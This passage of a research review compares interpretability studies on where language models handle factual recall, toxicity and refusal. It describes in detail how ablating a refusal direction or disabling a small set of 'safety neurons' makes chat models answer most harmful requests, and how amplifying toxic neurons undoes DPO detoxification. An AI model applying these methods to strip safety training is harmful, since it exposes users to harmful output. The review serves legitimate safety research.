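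Qwen3 is a less clear failure than its two non-overlapping ranges suggest, because the base model's profile is broad. Restoring layer 8 recovered 0.831 of the lost probability, and restoring layer 14 recovered 0.695. Layers 7 to 11 averaged 0.70, and layers 13 to 16 averaged 0.66. The choice of layers 6–11 over 12–17 was therefore based on a fairly small difference, measured on 48 prompts.

In the tuned model, layer 14 rose to 1.11 and overtook layer 8, which hardly changed, at 0.808. The later range also had the larger total, 5.4 against at most 4.3 for layers 6 to 11. Something does seem to have changed in Qwen3, but "recall moved six layers up" describes it poorly, because layer 8 did not fade.

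It is hard to judge how much of the rise is real. The score divides the recovered probability by the lost probability, so a score above 1 means that the repaired run gave the right answer a higher probability than the clean run did. Prompts where the noise did little damage can produce very large scores. For example, a prompt that lost 0.01 and gained 0.04 from restoration scores 4. Five or six such prompts among the 41 could account for the whole rise at layer 14. Park and Jo left out low-confidence facts when they compared peak heights across models, because the ratio becomes unstable when the loss is small.

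The two Qwen3 averages may also cover different facts, because only 48 and 41 of the 100 prompts were valid and the two sets need not overlap. The wording of the prompts also matters, as Benz and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. A fair comparison would trace both versions of Qwen3 on prompts valid in both, then resample those prompts many times to see how often the best range moves.

### More than one route to a fact

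A broad profile could also arise if the model can finish recalling a fact at several depths. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layer where recall is complete. They froze the subject's activation at some layer, fed that vector to every layer above, and checked whether the answer stayed right. Across 2,000 facts per model, the earliest layer at which it did averaged 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.0 in Qwen3-8B. These are close to the peaks that Kwon and colleagues found by restoration, at layer 4 in both versions of Llama and layer 8 in the base Qwen3.

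Hochman and colleagues then tested which of the layers up to that point were needed for the model to recall the fact. They passed the subject's activation through only a few chosen layers and gave the layers in between activations from a different subject. If the model still answered correctly, it did not need those in-between layers. The shortest sequences of layers they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen3, counting the embedding. A third of the sequences in Llama and 79 per cent of those in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer. So no single layer retrieved the fact, and the layers involved were not always consecutive.

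They also continued the search past the layer where recall was normally complete, and found a second sequence that gave the right answer for 80 per cent of the facts in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen3. These second sequences ended at much later layers, on average 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen3.

Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use these deeper routes in normal operation. The depth also depended on the intervention. When they stopped feeding in the other subject's activations, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7. But a second route could explain the Qwen3 result. If instruction tuning made the deeper route stronger without weakening the shallow one, the effect at layer 14 would rise while the effect at layer 8 stayed the same. Running the search on the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 would test this.

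### What carries over between families

OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, so the layer-number and relative-depth grades are equivalent here. The claim fails both, because the same test on the same kind of facts gave best ranges with no layer in common in the base models (8–13 and 2–7). The best ranges in the two tuned models don't overlap either.

A looser version of the claim does hold in GPT-2 XL, OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, whose peaks all lie in the lower half of the network. Four random peaks would all fall there one time in 16, so this is weak evidence of anything specific to facts. It is also partly expected, because attention has to move information from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt early enough for the model to use it there.

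The order in which different kinds of knowledge appear across a model's layers may be more stable than the exact layers they occupy. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules, such as mathematical formulas, in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all three, a rule's formula and its description in words peaked in earlier layers than specific instances of the rule did.

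The strongest effect has mostly been at the subject's last token in other models too. Park and Jo traced six further models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Medium, and found this pattern in five of them. In the sixth, a diffusion model derived from GPT-2 Medium, the effect peaked at the subject's first token. The position can also vary between facts. When Meng and colleagues traced who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the subject.

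The claim that MLPs are the kind of component involved also holds across these models, with the reservation about attention in Qwen. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) applies the severing test to Gemma-2-2B and finds the largest gap between MLPs and attention at layers 3 to 10, which fits the same pattern. MLPs also play a similar role in the four models that Choe and colleagues compared, where severing them removed 70 to 89 per cent of the effect. None of these studies compared directions between models, so that grade remains untested.

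There is little evidence from larger models. The largest model traced at the subject's last token in these studies is still GPT-NeoX, from 2022. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each layer in these models has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The best layer was 44 of 48 in Qwen3 and 19 of 32 in Mixtral.

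Lu and colleagues patched at the last token of the prompt rather than the last token of the subject, so they measured a later stage of recall. The much later layers they found therefore neither support nor contradict the claim about early MLPs. Even at that stage, the two models differed in how far the effect could be narrowed down. In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of layer 44's effect. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than others active in the same layer, and only the pair chosen by the model stood out.

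## Toxicity: a small set of neurons, tested in more models

The best-known claim about toxicity names individual neurons inside MLPs, whereas the claims about factual recall concern whole layers or ranges of layers. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that push the model towards toxic words. They argued that direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the model less toxic by keeping these neurons from firing. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its original version.

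### How a neuron can be toxic

Each neuron in an MLP has two vectors. Its key vector k determines when it fires, and its value vector v is what it then adds to the running sum. For an activation x entering the MLP, the output is

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A neuron therefore adds a lot of its value vector when x points the same way as its key, and very little otherwise. The value vectors are weights, so they stay fixed while the model runs, and only the multipliers m depend on the text. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 value vectors in total.

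To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using the last layer's activations averaged over all tokens. The probe is a vector in activation space, so they ranked every neuron's value vector by its cosine similarity to the probe and kept the top 128. They then multiplied value vectors by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which words each neuron makes more likely. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

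The paper's seven example neurons are all in layers 12 to 19, in the upper half of the network. The method may favour later layers, though, because an early neuron whose output leads to toxic words only after further processing need not resemble a probe trained on the last layer.

### What preference training did to the neurons

After DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations, GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text. The toxic value vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their old versions, but their neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues traced this to small changes spread over many neurons in earlier layers, which together shifted the activations entering the later MLPs so that they no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys.

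They didn't find this shift in Llama-2-7B. There, each multiplier m is the product of two terms, one of them a gate, and DPO reduced both for the toxic neurons. So the explanation of how training silences the neurons already differed between the first two models.

Lee and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect of DPO training. When they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten in the trained GPT-2 Medium, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level. In the trained Llama-2, forcing eight gates open raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, and tripling the other term raised it to 0.244. Llama-2 scored 0.359 before training, so the larger increase restored about half of the toxicity that DPO had removed.

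These experiments show that a few neurons can produce toxic text, but not that training made the model less toxic by silencing them, because making a neuron's key vector ten times as long can activate the neuron more strongly than before training. Measuring how much these neurons contributed to the drop in toxicity requires setting only them to their post-training levels in the original model and seeing how far toxicity falls.

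### The retest in four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues ran that experiment on GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). Lee, the first author of the original paper, is also an author of this one. The team trained a probe for each model and selected the 256 value vectors most similar to it. They also trained each model with DPO on the earlier paper's pairs. Then they patched the 256 corresponding neurons in each pre-DPO model, fixing each neuron's activation at its average after DPO.

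They repeated this using only those of the 256 neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included a toxic word.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Neurons with toxic words | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
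| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |

The original explanation accounts for only about a quarter of the effect in the model it came from, and for less in the others. In Mistral, the 256 neurons account for 16.5 per cent of the effect, but almost none of that comes from the 14 that recognizably promote toxic words.

Yang and colleagues put the toxic neurons at under 0.05 per cent of all MLP neurons. That figure fits the smaller sets in the three newer models, but 256 neurons are 0.26 per cent of the total in GPT-2 Medium, 0.11 per cent in Gemma and 0.06 per cent in Llama and Mistral. Some of GPT-2's higher share may reflect this wider coverage, but coverage can't fully explain the differences between models, because Llama and Mistral have the same number of neurons and their shares differ by a factor of five.

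The patching method could bias these shares in either direction. Fixing a neuron at its average removes any bursts of activity on particular words, which may exaggerate the neuron's contribution to DPO's effect, but backup components could compensate for the patched neurons and hide part of their contribution. The shares also depend on the measure used. An earlier workshop paper on the same question, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, measured how much less the toxic neurons wrote along the probe's direction and attributed 31.8 per cent of the reduction to them, which still leaves most of the effect unexplained.

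### Where the rest of the reduction comes from

Yang and colleagues looked for the remainder by calculating how much each MLP neuron adds along the probe's direction before and after DPO. In each model, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons added less toxicity after training, and the others added more. DPO's overall effect was the small difference between these decreases and increases.

They sorted the neurons that helped into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's average activation before training was positive or negative. Negative activations matter because σ doesn't cut them off at exactly zero. Suppose a neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, with a projection of −1 on the probe's direction, and its activation is −0.10. The neuron adds 0.10 of toxicity. If training moves the activation to −0.04, it adds only 0.04.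 Each such shift has little effect, but about half of the neurons in the three newer models, and 87 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, have negative average activations.

Patching all four groups together produced 121 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 117 per cent in Mistral, 94 per cent in Gemma and 85 per cent in Llama. Patching only the neurons that had moved the wrong way made all four models more toxic than they were originally.

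This is good evidence that the effect is widely distributed, but weaker evidence that the four groups are real units. Sorting neurons by two yes-or-no properties always gives four groups, so we would expect to find the same four in every model. Yang and colleagues also left out every neuron that had moved the wrong way, which probably explains why patching could outperform DPO.

The effects of different sets of neurons also aren't additive, so the percentages in the table are not shares of a fixed total. In Mistral, patching the roughly 71,000 helpful neurons that have toxic value vectors and positive activations lowered toxicity only from 0.507 to 0.502, much less than patching the 256 neurons did.

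In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues avoided choosing neurons after the fact by selecting them for their alignment with the probe, using no information from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons in the original models by just 1 per cent each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.241 in Llama, the same as after DPO, and to slightly below the DPO level in the other three models. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text. Many tiny shifts can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

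### Toxic neurons recur, but their importance doesn't

Toxic neurons could exist in every model without accounting for the change in behaviour. Every model has 256 value vectors that are most similar to a probe, so finding such a set doesn't show that the neurons are toxic. A better test is whether they promote toxic words. Some do in all four of Yang and colleagues' models and in Llama-2, but the numbers are small, with 59 of 256 in GPT-2 Medium and only three in Gemma. Counting how many of 256 randomly chosen neurons promote toxic words would show whether three is more than chance.

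The selection also depends on the quality of the probe, which high accuracy can overstate. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a similar probe on 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic comments. Labelling every comment "non-toxic" would be right for 90.4 per cent of them, and their probe reached 94.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues' probes scored between 91.0 per cent, in Mistral, and 96.1 per cent, in Gemma. If their comments had a similar mix, the Mistral probe was barely more accurate than labelling everything "non-toxic". But subtracting its direction from the last layer reduced Mistral's toxicity from 0.507 to 0.350, so the direction captured something the model uses.

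Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that toxic neurons can control behaviour. They studied mGPT, a multilingual model with 196,608 MLP neurons, and took the 100 value vectors most similar to their toxicity probe. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons that were active after toxic English prompts. Lowering the activations of those 36 neurons cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The same neurons became less active in all 17 languages after DPO on English text alone.

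This result need not conflict with the retest, because the two interventions differ. Li and colleagues lowered the neurons' activations by an amount they chose, whereas Yang and colleagues changed them only as much as DPO does. A small set of neurons can strongly affect toxicity even if DPO makes little use of it. Nobody seems to have run the retest's version of patching on mGPT, so we don't know how much of DPO's effect passes through that model's 36 neurons.

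The neurons' depth also varies. The value vector most similar to the probe is in layer 19 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1 and layer 22 of 32 in Mistral, at relative depths of 0.69 to 0.79. In Gemma-2 it is in layer 4 of 26, and the other two neurons with toxic words are in layers 3 and 18. A claim that toxic neurons are in the upper layers would therefore fail in Gemma-2.

### Neurons that detect toxicity, and other candidates

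Other studies choose neurons by how well their activity indicates that a text is toxic. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) report an average AUROC of 0.55 for single neurons on English comments, barely above chance, and 0.63 for whole layers. The pattern was the same in all four models they compared, including Llama-3.1. They argue that earlier work confused neurons that detect toxicity with neurons that generate it. Lee and colleagues chose neurons by what the neurons output, so poor detection scores don't count against their claim.

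But the two roles may overlap. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a method that dampens neurons according to how well they detect toxicity. The method reduced toxic output in several models, including by a factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

Other researchers place toxicity in different parts of the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *CausalDetox*, isolate a minimal set of attention heads that they consider necessary and sufficient for toxic output. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) treats toxicity as a subspace, a small set of directions shared across layers. In the models tested in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), such a subspace took up 0.12 to 0.47 per cent of activation dimensions, which would be 5 to 19 directions out of 4,096.

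*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many separate features, and identifies three to eight features related to toxicity in each layer studied, in both of its models. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) finds that intervening at the final layer of Mistral-7B reduces toxicity most, from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent, but makes the text noticeably less fluent.

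These findings could be compatible. Attention heads could bring in the hostile context, MLP neurons across many layers could turn it into toxic words, and the final layer would then contain the sum of their contributions. But the studies each used a different test, so we can't tell from their results which kind of component matters most. Finding out would require running the same test on heads, neurons and directions in the same model.

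### Changes that still need testing

DPO is a form of fine-tuning, and it left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged in all the models that Lee and Yang and their colleagues trained. This is a lenient test, because DPO keeps the new model close to the old one. A harder test would be to fine-tune a model more heavily, train a new probe on it and compare the new top 256 neurons with the original ones. Two random sets of 256 from Llama-3.1's 458,752 neurons would share 0.14 neurons on average, so even an overlap of ten would be far above chance. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, either after ordinary instruction tuning or between two models trained from different seeds.

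The same gap exists for quantization. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of neurons that never fire barely changes, but it doesn't track the neurons linked to toxicity. *Attestable Audits* (2025) measures only behaviour. Out of 500 responses, 10 were toxic at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. Similar counts could come from the same neurons or from different ones. DPO's effect depends on many small shifts in activation, so it would also be worth checking whether rounding disturbs those shifts more than it disturbs a few strongly active neurons.

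The newest models in the retest, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, date from 2024. There seems to be no equivalent patching test for Qwen or OLMo, or for mixture-of-experts models, where a toxic neuron can contribute only if the model sends the token to the expert containing that neuron.

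## Refusal: which layers, in which models, by which test

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly during safety training, after pretraining. Researchers have given at least five different answers to where in the model this behaviour lies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in each of 13 chat models that controls whether the model refuses. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identified a small set of consecutive layers. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributed refusal to neurons in the early layers, most of them in attention.

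Two studies from 2026 also point to different layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found that MLPs matter more than attention, especially at layers 8 to 11. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that answer spoken requests and found the largest effects above the middle of the network.

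| Study | Test | Models | Place named | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Remove a direction at all layers, or add it at one | 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | One direction, computed at layers 10 to 62 | 0.26–0.78 |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Compare activations, then scale weights | Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini | Five to nine neighbouring layers | 0.19–0.61 |
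| Zhao and colleagues | Switch off neurons from the bottom up | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Neurons in the first 10 or 16 layers, mostly attention | Up to 0.31 or 0.50 |
| Zong and colleagues | Transplant weights | A Qwen-based pair and a Llama pair | MLPs at layers 8–11 | 0.25–0.39 |
| Foo and Lee | Remove a direction at one layer | Five audio models | Layers 16–20 | 0.57–0.71 |

The models and the tests both differ from row to row, so the table can't show whether refusal is located in different layers in different models.

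### One direction, thirteen source layers

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, and for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, they subtracted the mean activation on the harmless set from the mean on the harmful set. They kept the resulting direction whose removal made refusal least likely on 32 further harmful instructions, judging by the first token of the reply (often the "I" of "I cannot"). Adding the direction also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave other replies almost unchanged.

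The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the chosen direction made them refuse far fewer, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues' claim about refusal concerns a direction rather than a layer. They removed the direction at every layer, so the result can't show at which layers it is needed. They added it only at the layer where they had computed it, which shows that adding it at that layer is enough to cause refusal. That layer varied widely across models.

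| Family | Source layer, by model size | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15 of 24, 17 of 32, 23 of 40, 62 of 80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi | 20 of 32, 37 of 60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma | 10 of 18, 14 of 28 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama-2 | 14 of 32, 26 of 40, 21 of 80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama-3 | 12 of 32, 25 of 80 | 0.38, 0.31 |

The source layer's relative depth ranges from 0.26 to 0.65 across the three Llama-2 models alone, so we can't infer the depth from a model's family. The search also excluded the top fifth of each model's layers, where a direction may represent only the word that opens a refusal. Qwen-72B's source layer, 62, is just below the cut-off at layer 64, and a search without that rule might have picked a higher layer.

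None of the 13 source layers is in the lowest quarter of its model. If every permitted layer were equally likely, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Across model families, the source layer seems to lie above the lowest quarter, but its exact depth varies.

The models also differ in how much of their refusal depends on the direction. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of 159 test requests when it had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), but to only 22.6 per cent with its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe. Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 74.8 per cent with no system prompt, 79.2 per cent with its own and 75.5 per cent with Llama-2's. Llama-2 therefore seems to have another way to refuse, which its system prompt activates.

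### Safety layers by number and by depth

To find the layers that distinguish malicious queries from normal ones, Li, Yao and colleagues compared how activations for the two kinds of query change from layer to layer. They then scaled the weights of candidate layers and measured how often the model refused harmless queries. In each of four models they found a short run of "safety layers", which they propose freezing during fine-tuning.

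| Model | Safety layers | Layers in model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 18 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 32 | 0.34–0.47 |

The ranges for Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B both start at layer 6 and have six of seven layers in common. They differ in relative depth, because layer 6 is a third of the way up Gemma but less than a fifth of the way up Llama. Gemma's range starts near the relative depth where Llama's ends. The ranges for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, by contrast, start five layers apart but at almost the same relative depth.

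The four models' layer ranges overlap little, whether compared by layer number or by relative depth. Layer 11 is the only layer in all four ranges, and its relative depth is 0.34 in three of the models and 0.61 in Gemma. By relative depth, the ranges overlap only between 0.34 and 0.38.

The ranges for the three 32-layer models all include layers 11 and 12. Three ranges of these lengths, placed at random, would all share at least one layer about 15 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence for a common location. The two Llama models agree better, with seven of nine layers in common, but they have very similar architectures.

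### Attention neurons in the early layers

Zhao and colleagues use "neuron" for any single row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLPs. They estimated how much switching off each neuron would change its layer's output, and called a neuron a safety neuron if the change was large for every harmful query they tried.

Switching off about 0.5 per cent of neurons raised the average rate of harmful answers from 4 to 87 per cent in Llama-2-7B, from 19 to 83 per cent in Llama-3-8B, and from 37 to 87 per cent in Mistral-7B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised the rate by at most three points. Each model's average score on two tests of general ability fell by no more than three points, so the damage was fairly specific to safety.

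Zhao and colleagues switched off these safety neurons from the bottom layer upwards. Safety had almost completely broken down by the tenth layer in Llama-2 and Mistral, and by the sixteenth in Llama-3. When they worked from the top down, safety broke down only once nearly all the safety neurons were off.

Damaging only the safety neurons in the upper layers is therefore not enough to break refusal. But the comparison favours early layers, because damage there also distorts the input to every layer above. The result shows that refusal needs the early neurons, though layers after the first 10 may also help determine whether the model refuses.

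The claim about attention is less well supported. In Llama-2-7B, 77 per cent of the safety neurons were in attention, although attention has fewer than half as many parameters as the MLPs. Zhao and colleagues measured the change in the layer's output for MLP neurons, but for attention neurons they approximated it with the change in attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The two measures have different scales, so the 77 per cent figure depends partly on the cut-off used for each.

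Even within one model, the set of neurons depended on the language of the prompts. The sets for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese typically overlapped by less than 30 per cent.

### What a weight transplant brings back

Zong and colleagues looked for the weights that transfer refusal from a safety-trained model to a counterpart without that training. They used two pairs of models. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version further trained on about 15,000 safety examples, both with 28 layers. The second is Llama-3.1-8B and a version with safety fine-tuning, both with 32 layers.

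They copied selected weights from the safer model into the less safe one and counted how many harmful requests the modified model refused. They used 30 requests from each of three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The safer model had refused all of these requests and the less safe one had answered them all, so a count of 30 on a benchmark means that copying the weights reproduced all of the safer model's refusals.

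| Weights copied | Refusals out of 30, Qwen-based pair | Refusals out of 30, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| All attention | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLPs | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

In every comparison, transplanting the MLPs restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention. On 100 further prompts for the Qwen-based pair, the counts were 61 for the MLPs and 8 for attention. This is the study's strongest result, but the MLP transplants were larger. MLPs have about four times as many weights as attention in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen-based models. Copying equal numbers of weights would be a fairer test of which component matters more.

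Zong and colleagues then copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers. For each pair and benchmark, they searched for the best block, then the best one to add to it, and so on. Layers 8–11 were the first block chosen in all six searches.

The margins in those six wins were small. In the Qwen-based pair, layers 8–11 restored 7 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, compared with 6 and 9 for the next-best block, and tied with four other blocks at 3 on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, they restored 2 refusals to the next block's 1 on TwinPrompt and 1 to 0 on AdvBench, and no block restored any on SGXSTest. Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting replies that were safe but not refusals.

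The larger set of 100 prompts gives better evidence, though only for the Qwen-based pair. On those prompts, layers 8–11 restored 13 refusals, and the next-best block, layers 20–23, restored 11. Over all 190 prompts for this pair, layers 8–11 produced 33 refusals, and no other block produced more than 22. Layers 8–11 are probably the best single block in this pair, but not by much.

Some of these refusals may not come from the transplant. The models generated their replies with some randomness, so a base model that answered a request once might refuse it the next time. Running the unmodified base models again would show how many refusals to expect without a transplant. This check matters most for the weaker blocks, which produced only 4 to 8 refusals per 100 prompts.

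The two pairs also differ in which half of the network matters more. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 30 refusals across the three benchmarks and the second half restored 2. In the Qwen-based pair, the second half restored more refusals on the larger set, 44 compared with 24, even though the best single block was in the first half.

Copying the middle five layers restored nothing in the Llama pair. In a 32-layer model, those would be roughly layers 14 to 18, so the transplant probably missed layers 8–11, which Zong and colleagues call "mid-network". The result therefore need not contradict the claim about layers 8–11, but it does count against any looser claim that refusal is "in the middle".

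The effects of the blocks also aren't additive. On TwinPrompt, six blocks restored 24 refusals in the Qwen-based pair, but adding the seventh lowered the count to 19. On AdvBench, layer 8 alone restored 6 and layer 9 alone restored 5, but together they restored only 2. With only 30 prompts, chance could explain some of these reversals. But on the larger set, adding the last block also lowered the count slightly, from 64 to 61, and five of the six original searches had at least one drop.

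Copying all the MLPs also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests that had been chosen because the safer model refused them and the base model didn't. So the MLPs carried over a tendency to refuse as well as the ability to recognize harm. Copying layers 8–11 alone caused only one such refusal.

These results do not rule out the claim that safety neurons are mostly in attention. If attention heads learned to pick out harmful content during pretraining and safety training barely changed them, a transplant would miss them, but switching them off could still break refusal. This explanation fits the finding that probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in models without safety training. Switching off safety neurons in the two pairs that Zong and colleagues used could test it.

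### One test in three model families

Foo and Lee ran the same test on five audio models, each of which attaches a speech component to a language model from the Qwen, Llama or Mistral family. At each layer, they computed a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they removed the direction only at that layer. They then measured the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with its scores for words that open an answer, such as "Sure".

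In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, the margin was normally 6.85. Removing the direction lowered it by 0.10 at layer 8, 2.51 at layer 14, 7.10 at layer 16 and 9.19 at layer 17. The effect then declined slowly and was still about half its maximum at layer 26. The direction at layer 8 already separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, so a probe would have suggested layer 8 even though removing the direction there had little effect.

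Layer 8 may still contribute, because later layers can restore a signal that was removed at a single layer. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. But layer 15 has a large effect on its own, so this result doesn't show how much the earlier layers matter.

The choice of harmless prompts also changed the result. The harmful prompts were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates. With more natural harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 fell by about three-quarters, from 7.10 to 1.79. Layer 8 still had almost no effect (0.03), so the order of the two layers stayed the same.

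The other four models also had their largest effects in the language model rather than where speech enters it. Foo and Lee report them at layer 18 of 30 for Voxtral, layer 20 of 32 for both Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, and layer 20 of 28 for Audio Flamingo 3. The relative depths are similar, from 0.60 to 0.71, but the effect forms a broad plateau across layers in Voxtral and a peak in DeSTA2.5.

A lower refusal margin didn't always lead to a harmful answer. Removing the direction lowered the margin by a similar amount in all four models, but it turned 75 per cent of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49 per cent in Voxtral, 10 per cent in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. In DeSTA2.5, then, the test located something that affects how a reply begins but not whether the model refuses.

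In Qwen2.5-Omni, a refusal direction computed from written prompts had 99 per cent as much effect on spoken prompts as one computed from speech. By contrast, the early site for factual recall stayed inactive in LLaVA-style models when the subject was shown as an image. But the spoken prompts were word-for-word readings of the written ones, so Qwen2.5-Omni may have been transcribing them internally.

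### Refusing to help and declining to guess

A model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small models on factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the model would decline or make up an answer kept improving up to the last of the 28 layers. Adding this result to the table of claims about harmful requests would make refusal seem to happen at the top of the network.

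But the top layers may only show which word comes next. Kazei used three methods to find directions for declining in Qwen3-1.7B, and the resulting directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along any of them made most of the answers that the model had invented begin like refusals, typically with "As". Only about a third of those replies went on to decline, and forcing the model to start with the same words led it to decline just as often. Arditi and colleagues excluded the top fifth of layers to avoid this kind of direction.

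Refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds have something in common. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has a question the model can't answer, a request it should refuse on safety grounds, and an acceptable version of each. They computed one direction for each kind of refusal in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in a further-tuned version of each model.

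The two directions were most alike at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (an overlap of about 49 to 63 per cent, measured by squared cosine). This does not show that refusal depends most on the directions there. Signals specific to one kind of refusal emerged mainly in the upper layers.

The overlap was also lopsided. A probe trained on safety refusals identified the unanswerable questions with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on unanswerable questions identified the safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A study that trains its probe on unanswerable questions could therefore miss much of what distinguishes harmful requests.

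*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy refusals are more similar to each other than to those for refusing requests beyond the model's abilities.

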